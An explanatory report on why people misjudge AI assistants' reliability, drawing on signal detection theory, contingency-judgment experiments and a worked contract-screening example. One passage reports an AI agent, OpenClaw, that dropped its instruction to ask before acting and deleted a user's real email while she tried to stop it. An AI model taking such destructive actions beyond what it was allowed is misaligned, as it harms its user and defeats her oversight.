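# How Users and Overseers Misjudge AI Reliability from Remembered Successes

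## The four outcomes to count when judging an AI assistant

An AI assistant's reliability is how often it is right on a stated kind of task. People who depend on an assistant rarely measure this. They estimate it from the cases they have seen, noticed and remembered, and that estimate affects how closely they check its next piece of work. Much of the basic evidence on how people misjudge AI comes from older research on similar judgments, and experiments on AI assistants supply only part of it. Psychologists have long asked people to judge whether two events go together, and human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have watched operators form opinions of alarms, autopilots and detection aids.

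Suppose a lawyer has an AI assistant screen contracts for faulty clauses. She is its overseer, which means anyone who checks, approves or supervises an assistant's work, including an ordinary user deciding whether to accept an answer. After a few months, she remembers several faults the assistant caught, including a missing liability cap and a renewal clause that two colleagues had overlooked, and she concludes that it is reliable. Her memories may be accurate, but they are all of correct flags. To judge reliability, she also needs to count the incorrect flags, the faulty contracts the assistant failed to flag, and the sound contracts it correctly left unflagged. The last group is usually the largest, but people rarely remember it.

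### Two hundred contracts

Suppose the assistant has screened 200 contracts, 40 of them faulty. It flagged 30 and stayed silent on 170.

| | Contract is faulty | Contract is sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant flags it | 24 hits (A) | 6 false alarms (B) | 30 |
| Assistant is silent | 16 misses (C) | 154 correct refusals (D) | 170 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The names of the four outcomes come from signal detection theory, which researchers first developed to describe how a listener decides whether a faint sound was there or only noise. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) applies them to an automated threat detector. A hit means the detector flagged a real threat, and a false alarm means it flagged one that wasn't there. A miss is a real threat it failed to flag. A correct refusal means it raised no flag when there was no threat. Signal detection theory calls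 this a "correct rejection", but "refusal" also suits assistants that decline to answer.

Several percentages come out of these four numbers, and any of them could pass in conversation for "how reliable it is".

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: how often the assistant is right, flag or no flag | (24 + 154) / 200 | 89% |
| Share of flags that are right | 24 / 30 | 80% |
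| Share of faults caught | 24 / 40 | 60% |
| Share of silences that are right | 154 / 170 | about 91% |
| Delta P: how much likelier a fault is after a flag than after silence | 24/30 − 16/170 | about 0.71 |

Most people would quote accuracy, but most of it comes from the 154 sound contracts that needed no flag. An assistant that never flagged anything would be 80% accurate on this pile and catch no faults.

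Delta P is harder to fool. It comes from psychology experiments without AI, in which people judge, for instance, whether eating shrimp goes with an allergic reaction. Allan, Hannah and colleagues, in *The Psychophysics of Contingency Assessment*, give the formula, using the same four cells:

delta P = A / (A + B) − C / (C + D)

For the contracts, delta P is 0.80 minus 0.09, so a flagged contract is about 71 percentage points more likely to be faulty than an unflagged one. The flags therefore carry a lot of information. If the software instead picked 30 of the 200 contracts at random, on average 6 of its picks would be faulty, as would 34 of the 170 contracts it left alone. Because a fifth of each group would be faulty, delta P would be zero and the flags would carry no information, but the lawyer would still have six correct flags to remember.

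People tend to weigh the four numbers unequally even when they have all of them. If the lawyer reads only the flagged contracts, she has just two, the 24 correct flags and the 6 false alarms. She would be right that 80% of the flags were correct, but she could easily take this to mean that the assistant finds 80% of the faulty contracts, when it finds 60%. Nothing she has read could correct her, because the flagged contracts would look the same whether the unread pile held no faulty contracts, meaning the assistant caught them all, or 96, meaning it caught a fifth.

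Something close to that second possibility happened with 1980s search software rather than AI. In *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, Blair and Maron (1985) worked with two lawyers defending a large corporate lawsuit who needed documents from a collection of just under 40,000. The lawyers said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents on each point. Paralegals kept searching until the lawyer who had made the request stated in writing that the search had reached that level. The lawyers judged an average of 79% of the retrieved documents relevant. Blair and Maron then drew samples from likely parts of the remaining collection and had the lawyers judge them without knowing where they came from. The searches had found about 20% of the relevant documents, and the true share may be lower because the sampling covered only part of the collection.

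Blair and Maron tried to find out whether the lawyers had mistaken the share of returned documents that were relevant for the share of relevant documents that were returned. If high relevance in the results satisfied the lawyers, the searches they accepted at the first attempt should have had an unusually high share of relevant documents. The share for those searches was 85%, but the difference could easily be chance, and with only 40 searches to analyse, the test was weak either way. The study therefore establishes the false belief but leaves its cause open. Blair and Maron's explanation of why the result would surprise users is that users see only the documents that come back.

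### Reliability, trust and reliance

Reliability is a property of the assistant, while trust is an attitude held by the overseer. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on older systems such as autopilots and factory controllers, defines this attitude as the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the assistant's output or on its silence. Some studies call following a flag "compliance" and use "reliance" only for holding back when no flag appears.

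Trust influences reliance but doesn't fully determine it. Lee and See point out that operators who trust a system may still leave it off because they have no time to engage it, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. People may also rely on a system they don't trust. A lawyer with a Friday deadline and 170 contracts that the assistant hasn't flagged may file them unread even if she has little faith in the assistant. An observer might wrongly infer from her heavy reliance that she trusts it.

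Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the system's reliability justifies, and a person can overtrust one part of an assistant's work while trusting another part appropriately. Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for how far a person trusts each of a system's functions separately. The lawyer needs at least two judgments of the contract assistant, one about its flags and one about its silences. A wrong silence is more serious than a wrong flag, even though silences are right more often (91% against 80%). The six wrong flags lead the lawyer to read six contracts unnecessarily, while the 16 wrong silences are faulty contracts that could be signed unread. Letting a contract through only because no flag appeared, when reading it would have exposed the fault, is a form of automation bias.

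### When the assistant answers questions

Most people meet AI as something that answers questions, not something that raises flags. The table carries over if an answer takes the place of a flag and declining takes the place of silence. Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?*, drew it up for large language models, the technology behind chat assistants:

| | Question has a good answer | Question has none |
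|---|---|---|
| Assistant answers | Hit if right, false alarm if wrong | False alarm |
| Assistant declines | Miss | Correct refusal |

An assistant can decline to answer by saying "I don't know" or by pointing out what is wrong with the question. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline when they should, counts both.

A contract screener can raise a false alarm in only one way, but an assistant can do so in two. It can get a sensible question wrong, or it can answer a question that should not have had an answer ("Why did Napoleon sell Alaska?"). Madhusudhan and colleagues count both as the same error. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, argues for keeping them apart, because in five fairly small models the signal that helped detect one kind was nearly useless for the other. On real questions from Reddit users, half of which rested on a false premise, a model's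 confidence in its own wording separated sound questions from unsound ones barely better than chance. An overseer therefore learns very little from a fluent answer about whether the question made sense.

An assistant pushed to avoid one kind of failure tends to fail more often in another way. Madhusudhan and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo, a since-superseded model, multiple-choice questions on South Indian classical music. Half of the questions had no right option except "I don't know / none of the above". With a plain prompt, the model declined 33% of the unanswerable questions and got 48% of the answerable ones right. When the prompt strongly urged it to avoid wrong answers, it declined 62% of the unanswerable questions and got 38% of the answerable ones right. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer.

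### Why one reliability figure cannot serve every task

The choice between contract screeners also depends on how bad each kind of error is. *A Process Model of Trust in Automation* (Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, 2014) tested four alarm systems in a simulated mining task. All four were equally good at telling a signal from noise, as measured by sensitivity, which signal detection theory calculates from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. But one had a hit rate of 91% and gave false alarms on 15% of the non-events, while another had a hit rate of 67% and gave false alarms on 3%. On the lawyer's pile, the first system's rates would mean about 36 faults caught and 24 false alarms, and the second's about 27 faults caught and 5 false alarms. The second system would be more accurate, at 91% to the first's 86%. But the first is the better choice if missing a fault is more than about twice as bad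 as a wasted reading, which is probably true of almost all contract work.

The share of flags that are right also depends on how common real problems are. Du and colleagues give the example of an airport scanner that detects 95% of threats and correctly passes 95% of harmless bags. If one bag in a hundred holds a threat, only 16% of the scanner's alarms are right, because 5% of the harmless bags is still far more bags than those with threats. The same would happen with the contract assistant if its 40 faulty contracts were among 2,000 instead of 200 and its rates stayed the same. It would still catch 24 faults, but it would also flag about 74 sound contracts. The share of its flags that are right would drop from 80% to about 25%, even though its accuracy would rise above 95%.

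Current models also rank differently depending on the measure. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a test of short factual questions whose headline score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, as a percentage of all questions. Declining to answer does not change the score. (They concede that, oddly, a model that declined every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested.) In the October 2026 version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 gives the most right answers, 68%, but its headline score is 46. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest headline score, 54. Of the questions that Carbon does not get right, it answers 11% wrongly and gives a partial answer or declines on the rest. These figures imply that Fable gives about 22 wrong answers per hundred questions, while Carbon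 gives about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones. Someone who checks every answer might well choose Fable, but someone who pastes answers straight into a brief should not. Rankings also vary by subject. In the 2025 results, models from three different laboratories led across the test's six fields.

Even a complete table for one task leaves out information an overseer needs. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that a success rate cannot distinguish an AI agent that fails on the same recognisable tasks from one that fails just as often at random. If all 16 missed faults were in leases, the lawyer could read the leases herself and leave the rest to the assistant, but she couldn't divide the work this way if the faults were scattered.

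Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability is meaningful only with a definition of failure, stated operating conditions and evidence, and that the evidence may no longer apply when the model, prompt or tools change. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta, had spent weeks trying out OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on the user's own computer, on a test inbox. It worked, but this was evidence of its reliability only under those operating conditions. When she used it on her real inbox in February 2026, the agent lost her instruction to ask before acting and deleted her mail while she ran to the computer to stop it, according to Goldman (2026) in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*. In a reply quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*,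 she wrote that she "got overconfident" because the workflow had worked for so long on her "toy inbox".

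## Why hits weigh more than misses and correct refusals

An overseer who has all four numbers still has to combine them, and people give them unequal weight. The evidence comes from the contingency task, in which a participant sees cases where a possible cause is present or absent and an outcome does or doesn't follow, then rates how strongly the two are related. The cases are shown one at a time or as totals in a two-by-two table. Cell A holds the cases with both cause and outcome, B those with the cause alone, C those with the outcome alone, and D those with neither. In the usual measure, delta P, no cell counts more than the others, so psychologists have generally treated unequal weighting as an error.

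None of these experiments involved an AI assistant. To carry their results over, put a flag in the place of the cause and a real fault in the place of the outcome, so that the cells run from hits (A) to correct refusals (D) as before. This is an inference, though the lawyer judging her contract assistant does face the same four counts. (A flag doesn't cause a fault, of course, but several of the experiments ask only whether one thing is a sign of another.)

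### The experiments

Smedslund (1963) gave student nurses a pack of 100 cards, each using letters to show a patient's symptom (A to E) and diagnosis (F to J). He asked them to go through the pack once, concentrating on symptom A and diagnosis F, and judge whether the symptom was worth attending to in making the diagnosis. Nearly all of them saw a link, according to *"The Concept of Correlation in Adults" Comes of Age* (2020), although the symptom was equally common in patients with and without the disease. In a second experiment, participants could analyse the cards however they liked, and fewer than one in five laid them out as a two-by-two table. Smedslund concluded that adults with no statistical training, so far as they reason statistically at all, tend to consider only the cases in which both things are present.

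That conclusion was too strong. Beyth-Marom (1982), in *Perception of correlation reexamined*, pointed out that telling people to concentrate on one symptom and one diagnosis directs them to cell A, so the students may have just followed Smedslund's instructions. In another experiment, on cloud seeding and rain, the instructions directed participants to cells A and D, and they relied on those two cells. Vallée-Tourangeau, Hollingsworth and Murphy (1998), in *'Attentional Bias' in correlation judgments?*, reran Smedslund's main experiment and found that participants could tell apart sets of cards with the same number of symptom-and-disease cases but different levels of correlation. Anyone counting only cell A would have rated those sets the same.

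People rely much more on cell A when they have to remember the cases. In *Estimates of Contingency Between Two Dichotomous Variables*, Arkes and Harkness (1983) reported seven experiments on this kind of judgment. In the first, they varied the row and column totals so that cell A took different values, and found that it could not fully explain people's estimates. Participants who had nothing to remember used fairly complex rules, but when Arkes and Harkness increased the load on memory, counting cell A became the most common strategy. They also found that people greatly overestimate very small counts, and that making one kind of case more noticeable can increase its influence while doing the same for another kind has no effect.

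The lawyer who thinks back over several months of contracts is much closer to the heavy-memory condition than to the easy one. Her memory is also selective. In *Judgment of Covariation*, a review of this research, Mata (2016) notes that people more readily recall cases that fit their expectations or stand out, and tend to interpret ambiguous cases as confirming what they already believe. The renewal clause that two colleagues had overlooked is one case that stands out. If she also overestimates small counts, her six false alarms may feel like ten, but she still wouldn't count the misses she has never come across.

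People weigh the four cells unequally even when they can see all the numbers. Wasserman, Dorner and Kao (1990), in *Contributions of specific cell information to judgments of interevent contingency*, asked college students whether an experimental drug affected a skin rash. Some students saw no numbers and only judged how important each kind of patient was. They rated patients who took the drug and improved (A) as most important, followed by those who took it and didn't improve (B), those who improved without it (C), and those who neither took it nor improved (D). Other students judged the drug from numbers, and the cells' influence on their judgments followed the same order. Another group did both tasks. Some of its members rated all four cells as equally important, but the cells' influence on their estimates of the drug's effect still followed the order A, B, C, D. Knowing that misses and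 correct refusals matter is apparently not enough to make an overseer give them equal weight.

In *Multiple Methods for Examining Biased Information Use in Contingency Judgments*, Levin, Wasserman and Kao (1993) also analysed participants individually, because a group average can hide differences between individuals. Participants judged the relationship between a fertilizer and whether plants bloomed. The researchers compared ratings of pairs of tables that differed in only one cell, and checked the results with analyses of variance and regressions. Most participants weighted the cells in the order A, B, C, D under every method of analysis. In a second experiment, cell A counted for significantly more among participants who expected the fertilizer to help than among those who expected it to harm. By the same pattern, an overseer who has high hopes for an assistant when adopting it would give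 its hits more weight than a reluctant colleague would.

A lawyer judging the contract assistant would usually give hits the most weight, followed by false alarms, misses and then correct refusals. False alarms are errors, and they outrank both misses and correct refusals, so this bias is not a general neglect of errors. The lawyer would notice the six sound contracts she read for nothing. She would give less weight to each of the 16 faulty contracts the assistant missed, even if someone showed her a list of them. For her purposes, misses should count for more than false alarms because they are the more serious errors.

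### Four ways to combine the counts

Psychologists have proposed several strategies people might use. The crudest is to count cell A. In its strict form, people infer a positive relation if A is the largest of the four cells and a negative one if it is the smallest. Another strategy compares A with B, either as a proportion or by subtraction. *A rule analysis of judgments of covariation between events* (Shaklee and Tucker, 1980) describes a third, the "sum of diagonals", which subtracts the disconfirming cases (B and C) from the confirming ones (A and D). The fourth is delta P.

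The table shows each strategy applied to the lawyer's assistant, to random picks, and to an assistant with the same 30 flags but 96 faulty contracts in the unread pile.

| Strategy | Lawyer's assistant (A 24, B 6, C 16, D 154) | Random picks (A 6, B 24, C 34, D 136) | Same flags, more misses (A 24, B 6, C 96, D 74) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell A only | 24 | 6 | 24 |
| A against B | 80% of flags right | 20% of flags right | 80% of flags right |
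| Sum of diagonals | +156 | +84 | −4 |
| Delta P | 0.71 | 0 | 0.24 |

Counting hits and comparing hits with false alarms both give the same result for the lawyer's assistant and for one that misses 80% of the faults. The strict form of the cell A rule gives no useful answer for either, since 24 hits is neither the largest count nor the smallest. The sum of diagonals separates those two, but it gives random picks a high score of +84, because most contracts are sound and leaving one unflagged at random is therefore usually right. Only delta P ranks all three roughly in order. The lawyer would still need to work out the miss rate separately, because delta P doesn't measure it.

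To find out which strategy people use, Shaklee and Tucker built problems on which the strategies give different answers. In one, the outcome occurs in 2 of 5 cases with the cause and 6 of 15 without it. Both rates are 40%, so there is no relation. But there are 11 confirming cases (2 + 9) and 9 disconfirming ones (3 + 6), so anyone summing the diagonals will report a link. Of 80 tenth-grade pupils, 14 answered as if they were looking only at cell A, 33 as if they were summing the diagonals, and 14 as if they were comparing the two percentages. The other 19 matched none of these strategies. Beyth-Marom later noted that comparing A with B gives the same answers on these problems as summing the diagonals, so the group of 33 is probably a mix of pupils using one or the other.

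The wording of the question matters too. In a second experiment by Shaklee and Tucker, whose figures Beyth-Marom published, some participants were explicitly asked how likely the outcome was under each condition. About 42% of them used the correct comparison, and none relied on cell A alone. They also had the numbers in a table, which is easier than judging from a stream of single cases. "Are its flags any good?" is a natural question for the lawyer to ask, but it can lead her to compare A with B. She would do better to ask how often faults turn up in flagged contracts and how often in unflagged ones.

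Beyth-Marom's own experiment suggests that how people interpret a relationship also depends on what is being related. She asked 273 volunteers what a strong relationship between two things means. When the two were a symptom and a disease in animals, each either present or absent, about a third chose a narrow reading, such as that many animals had both. When they were skin colour (dark or light) and temperature (high or low), fewer than 6% did. Only about one in eight chose the correct reading in each case. Flags and faults are like the symptom and the disease, because each is either present or absent. Neither "no flag" nor "no fault" has a name of its own, and people pay less attention to things that didn't happen.

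### Looking where the hypothesis points

One explanation for the order is positive testing, the tendency to check an idea by examining the cases in which it predicts something will happen. Someone checking whether flags mean faults would naturally open the flagged contracts and see how many are faulty. This is a sensible start, and it can prove the idea wrong, since every false alarm counts against it. But it covers only cells A and B. Cooper and Vallée-Tourangeau (2020), in *The effects of numeracy and presentation format on judgments of contingency*, give two reasons why B might get more weight than C. Comparing A with B follows the direction of time, from cause to effect. People are also more surprised when a cause fails to produce its effect than when the effect occurs without the cause.

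If positive testing causes the order, changing the hypothesis should change the order. Mandel and Vartanian tested this with 40 undergraduates in *Is the Weighting of Contingency Data Contingent on the Hypothesis Assessed?* (2006). Half judged how strongly a virus caused an illness, and the other half judged how strongly an antivirus prevented one. Each participant saw 24 sets of cases, one case at a time, and rated each set from 0 to 4. Mandel and Vartanian then calculated how closely the ratings followed the number of cases in each cell.

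| Cell | "The virus causes the illness" | "The antivirus prevents the illness" |
|---|---|---|
| A: cause present, illness present | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| B: cause present, illness absent | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| C: cause absent, illness present | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| D: cause absent, illness absent | 0.00 | 0.14 |

The heaviest weight moved from A to B, which is the confirming cell for a preventive hypothesis (the person took the antivirus and stayed well). This counts against a rival account, proposed earlier by Mandel himself, that people care most about whether a cause is enough on its own to produce its effect. If so, they would pay special attention to failures, which for an antivirus are in cell A, where the person took it and fell ill anyway. Cell A should then have gained weight, but it lost more than half. In a later experiment, *Weighting of contingency information in causal judgement* (2009), the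 same two psychologists found the usual order for causes and B, A, D, C for preventives.

So the order of the weights depends on what a person is trying to find out. Suppose one of the lawyer's colleagues suspects that the assistant's flags are usually wrong and sets out to show it. By the pattern in these experiments, he would give most weight to the false alarms. He and the lawyer might argue about whether 24 good flags outweigh six bad ones, but both would be considering only the 30 contracts the assistant flagged. The sceptic might give the misses even less weight than the lawyer does, since cell C falls to last place when people test for a negative relation.

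Goedert, Ellefson and Rehder found in *Differences in the weighting and choice of evidence* that people who considered a cause implausible asked more about cases in which it was absent. They were apparently doing positive testing of some other cause, which led them to cells they would otherwise have ignored. The lawyer can do something similar. If her hypothesis is "the assistant flags faulty contracts", she can start with contracts she knows to be faulty and see how many it flagged. This is still positive testing, but it compares A with C and so shows her the misses.

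### When extra weight on hits is rational

McKenzie and Mikkelsen (2007), in *A Bayesian view of covariation assessment*, argue that unequal weighting, which this report has so far treated as a mistake, usually isn't one. In their view, experimenters ask people to describe the cases in front of them, but people naturally do something more useful, which is to treat those cases as evidence about whether two things are related in the wider world. Observations that would be unlikely if the two things were unrelated are far more informative for that question than others.

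If two unrelated things each occur 10% of the time, both will occur in 1% of cases (0.1 × 0.1) and neither in 81%. McKenzie and Mikkelsen compare this with a moderate relation, a correlation of 0.5, where both occur in 5.5% of cases and neither in 85.5%. A case where both occur (cell A) is therefore 5.5 times as likely if the two are related as if they aren't (5.5 / 1). A case where neither occurs (cell D) is only 1.06 times as likely (85.5 / 81), so it is very weak evidence of a relation. Cases where only one occurs (cells B and C) are half as likely if the two are related, so they are evidence against a relation, stronger than D but weaker than A. This ranks A first, B and C equal second, and D last, which is close to what the experiments found.

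The argument depends on presence being rare. McKenzie and Mikkelsen prove that, as long as the overall frequency of each of the two things is the same whichever hypothesis is true, a case where both are present (A) is more informative than one where both are absent (D) exactly when the two frequencies add up to less than 100%. They think this is usually true because people mostly name things that are unusual. For example, most things are not red, and most people do not have a fever.

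They also tested whether people adjust when absence is the rare state. In their first experiment, 160 students learned from 50 profiles that a genotype and a personality trait were each present in either 10% or 90% of people. The students then chose which of two people gave stronger evidence of a link, one with both features or one with neither. When presence was rare, 16% chose the person with neither, compared with 39% when absence was rare. The shift was in the right direction, but most students still wrongly chose the person with both features when absence was rare.

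The second experiment, with 306 students, found a full reversal. Some participants looked for a relation between emotional problems and dropping out of school, both of which they knew to be rare. When the records listed a student as "emotionally disturbed: yes, dropped out: yes", participants took that student as the best evidence. When the same student was listed as "emotionally healthy: no, graduated: no", which is cell D, most still chose that student. Other participants judged an unfamiliar genotype and personality type, and they mostly chose whichever case was labeled yes/yes. McKenzie and Mikkelsen interpret this to mean that people use what they know about rarity, and assume "yes" is rare when they know nothing.

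This good defence fits the contract assistant rather well, since it flags 15% of contracts and 20% are faulty, which adds up to 35%. To test whether the flags are informative, the lawyer can compare her assistant with the one that picks at random. Hits make up 12% of cases with her assistant and would make up 3% with random picks, so a hit is four times as likely if the flags are informative. The middle column below gives this ratio for every outcome. A ratio under 1 is evidence against the assistant, and 0.25 is as strong against it as 4 is in its favour.

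| One more... | Informative flags or random picks? | Does it catch 90% of faults or 60%? |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | 12% / 3% = 4 | 18% / 12% = 1.5 |
| False alarm | 3% / 12% = 0.25 | 3% / 3% = 1 |
| Miss | 8% / 17% = 0.47 | 2% / 8% = 0.25 |
| Correct refusal | 77% / 68% = 1.13 | 77% / 77% = 1 |

Hits and false alarms deserve the most weight in judging whether the flags mean anything, misses deserve less, and correct refusals deserve very little. A lawyer who gave every contract the same weight would reason worse than one who followed the usual order. McKenzie and Mikkelsen therefore warn that training people to calculate delta P might not improve their judgments, or might make them worse. The lawyer still shouldn't ignore correct refusals. Each is weak evidence, but there are 154 of them, and their ratios multiplied together count for as much as about 14 hits.

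But by now the lawyer knows that the flags mean something. She needs to know how many faults the assistant misses, and the defence fails for that question. The right-hand column compares an assistant that catches 90% of faults with one that catches 60%, where both give false alarms at the same rate. A miss is four times as likely with the worse assistant, while a hit is only one and a half times as likely with the better one, since both catch most faults. It therefore takes between three and four hits to offset a single miss. False alarms and correct refusals don't help her tell the assistants apart, because both are equally likely with either one. Misses should therefore get the most weight here, although people usually rank them third.

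McKenzie and Mikkelsen's proof doesn't cover this comparison, because it requires both assistants to flag the same share of contracts, and these flag 21% and 15%. Their underlying principle still applies, but here it makes misses more informative, because a good assistant rarely misses a faulty contract. When the overseer is choosing between two possible catch rates that add up to more than 100%, a miss tells her more than a hit. If she were instead wondering whether the assistant catches 60% of faults or only 20%, a hit would tell her more. Few people would give contracts to an assistant they thought might catch only a fifth of the faults, so in practice misses will usually matter more.

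The defence also fits chat assistants poorly, because it assumes that presence is rare. Suppose 80% of the questions an assistant gets have a good answer, and it answers 90% of all the questions. These figures add up to more than 100%, so answers to sensible questions must be more common than correct refusals. An overseer checking whether the assistant can tell sensible questions from senseless ones would therefore learn more from one correct refusal than from one answer to a sensible question. People can make this adjustment when they know which events are rare, as the students did with the school records. Someone new to an assistant may not know, and would then rely on the label, as the students did with the unfamiliar genotype.

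### What a rating measures

It is also unclear what these experiments measure, because a person who rates a relation as strong has both formed an impression of it and decided how strong an impression must be to deserve that rating. Siegel, Allan and colleagues (2009), in *Applying Signal Detection Theory to Contingency Assessment*, argue that most studies don't separate the two. Signal detection theory separates them into sensitivity, which is the person's ability to tell a stronger relation from a weaker one, and the decision criterion, which is the point at which the person starts to call a relation strong.

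Suppose two lawyers watch the same assistant, whose true delta P is 0.5. Because memory and attention are imperfect, their impressions of it vary around that value with a standard deviation of 0.15. One lawyer calls the assistant reliable when her impression is above 0.4, and the other only when his is above 0.6. She will call it reliable about 75% of the time and he about 25%. They will often disagree, even though they are equally good at telling a good assistant from a poor one.

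Allan and colleagues built a procedure that separates sensitivity from criterion. Participants watched a stream of 60 frames, lasting about 12 seconds, in which a blue square and a red circle appeared together, separately or not at all. They then said whether the relation between square and circle was weak or strong. In the first experiment, four participants did this for 11 values of delta P, from 0 to 1, over ten sessions each. This produced thousands of judgments, enough to estimate each person's sensitivity and criterion. Across the experiments, changing how often the outcome occurred, or attaching explicit payoffs to the answers, moved the criterion but had little effect on sensitivity.

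A moving criterion could explain part of the order of influence. If people more readily call a relation strong when the outcome is frequent, each case affects the rating both as evidence and by shifting the criterion. A hit raises the rating in both ways, because it is evidence for the assistant and adds a faulty contract. A false alarm lowers it in both ways, because it is evidence against the assistant and adds a sound contract. The two effects partly cancel for a miss, which is evidence against the assistant but adds a faulty contract, and for a correct refusal, which is evidence for the assistant but adds a sound one. Hits and false alarms would then move ratings more than misses and correct refusals do, even in someone whose impression of the relation was perfectly balanced.

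The remedy depends on which problem the lawyer has. If she can't tell a good assistant from a poor one, she needs to see more of the assistant's misses. If she can tell them apart but sets her criterion too low, seeing more cases may change little, and she would do better to think about how a wrong verdict would harm her client. A single rating can't show which problem she has, but her firm could find out by having her judge several assistants whose error rates it already knows. If she rates them all highly but in the right order, her criterion is too low. If she gets the order wrong, she is missing something about the assistants themselves.

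## Judging whether the assistant helps without seeing unaided work

An assistant can be right nearly all the time without improving its user's work. If a lawyer's own letters would have been just as good, an assistant that drafts them without a mistake hasn't improved them, though it may have saved her some time. So an overseer also has to judge whether the lawyer's results are better with the assistant than without it. Counting correct and incorrect answers can't settle this, because the counts describe only the assistant's output. The overseer has to compare aided work with unaided work, and people who like the assistant soon do very little work without it.

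### Sixty-four good letters

Suppose the lawyer writes 100 letters over a winter, 80 with the assistant and 20 alone. A letter succeeds if her senior partner sends it unchanged.

| | Partner sends it | Partner rewrites it | Total | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the assistant | 64 | 16 | 80 | 80% |
| Without the assistant | 16 | 4 | 20 | 80% |

As with the contracts, Delta P is the difference between two rates, here the success rate with the assistant minus the success rate without it. It is 64/80 minus 16/20, which is zero, so these letters give no sign that the assistant helps. But the lawyer can remember 64 letters that went straight out when she used the assistant, and only 16 that did when she worked alone. That four-to-one ratio arises entirely because she used the assistant four times as often as she worked alone.

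If she concludes that the assistant is producing her good letters, she has what psychologists call an illusion of causality, the belief that one thing produces another when the outcome is equally likely without it.

When an assistant makes no difference, the expected number of aided successes is the number of tasks, times the share done with the assistant, times the success rate. For the letters that is 100 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 64. Either share can change the number without any change in what the assistant contributes:

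| Share written with the assistant | Share that succeed | Aided successes | Aided failures | Unaided successes | Unaided failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| 20% | 80% | 16 | 4 | 64 | 16 |
| 80% | 20% | 16 | 64 | 4 | 16 |
| 20% | 20% | 4 | 16 | 16 | 64 |

Delta P is zero in all four rows, but aided successes range from 4 to 64. Since people give the most weight to cases where the assistant was used and the task succeeded, their belief that the assistant helps should be strongest in the top row and weakest in the bottom row.

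### Frequent success and frequent use

Experiments support this, though with medicines instead of AI. Each participant plays a doctor, sees a series of patients who did or didn't take a new drug, learns who recovered, and rates the drug from 0 (useless) to 100 (perfectly effective). The researchers make recovery equally common with and without the drug, so the correct rating is 0.

Shankar, Byrom and colleagues (2024), in *On the interchangeability of presentation order for cause and effect*, ran this task with 85 people, who saw 40 patients for each rating. The researchers varied either the share of patients who recovered or the share who took the drug, and held the other at 50%.

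| What varied | Average rating when it was 20% | Average rating when it was 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients who recovered | 18.6 | 43.7 |
| Share of patients who took the drug | 31.3 | 43.5 |

Frequent recovery raised the rating of a useless drug by about 25 points, which psychologists call the outcome-density effect. Frequent use of the drug raised the rating by about 12 points, which they call the cause-density effect. This second effect was also less consistent, showing up clearly only in people who did that part of the experiment first.

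Frequent success can lead skilled overseers to overrate an assistant. A good lawyer doing routine work succeeds most of the time whatever tools she uses, and a useless tool looks best when success is that common. A struggling colleague would probably think less of the same assistant.

In two further experiments, with 96 and 97 people, Shankar and colleagues sometimes showed participants whether a patient had recovered before showing whether they had taken the drug. The order made little or no difference. By analogy, a supervisor who reads a finished report and only then learns that its author used AI probably has no protection against the illusion.

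Letters are rarely just good or bad, and density effects might have depended on the yes-or-no outcomes used in the laboratory. Chow, Colagiuri and Livesey (2019), in *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory*, therefore gave each patient a degree of improvement. In their second experiment, 56 people saw improvements from 1 to 99 and rated the drug from −100 (harmful) to +100 (helpful). The average rating was 33.6 among those who saw mostly large improvements and 16.5 among those who saw mostly small ones.

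Chow and colleagues also asked people how much an average patient would improve with the drug and without it. People predicted more improvement with the drug, which is still an illusion. But the gap between the two predictions was not reliably bigger when large improvements were common. The frequency of good outcomes mainly affected people's answers to "how effective is it?", so an overseer may do better to estimate her results with the assistant and without it separately.

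*When is a causal illusion an illusion?* points out that some of the outcome-density effect may be only a shift in criterion. The lawyer may have read her letters correctly but set a low bar for calling the assistant helpful.

### How users lose their comparison cases

In these experiments the researchers decided who took the drug. An overseer usually decides for herself when to use the assistant, and that decision also determines what she can later compare.

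In *Previous knowledge can induce an illusion of causality through actively biasing behavior*, Yarritu and Matute (2015) let 51 internet users choose, for each of 100 patients, whether to give a made-up drug called Batatrim. Patients recovered 80% of the time whether or not they received it. Beforehand, half the participants read that eight of ten patients who had taken the drug recovered, and the other half read that eight of ten patients who had *not* taken it recovered. Both statements were consistent with the recovery rate participants were about to see.

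People who had read about the treated patients gave the drug to 74% of their own patients and rated it 65 out of 100. The others gave it to 45% and rated it 45. At those rates of use, the first group would see about 59 treated patients recover and the second about 36. Four people in the first group treated every patient, so they never learned what happened without the drug. The difference between the groups' ratings almost disappeared once Yarritu and Matute accounted for how often people gave the drug.

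To check this, they ran the task again with 114 people who could only watch, and set the share of treated patients at 80% or 50% themselves. The opening statement now had no significant effect on the ratings, while the share of treated patients still did. So the expectation seems to have worked by changing what people did, which then changed what they saw. (It may have other routes as well. In the fertilizer experiment by Levin and colleagues, people's expectations were linked to how they weighed the cases.)

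A colleague who tells the lawyer "eight of my ten letters with it went straight out" could affect her in the same way. The remark may be true, but she would use the assistant more because of it, collect more aided successes, and take them as confirmation.

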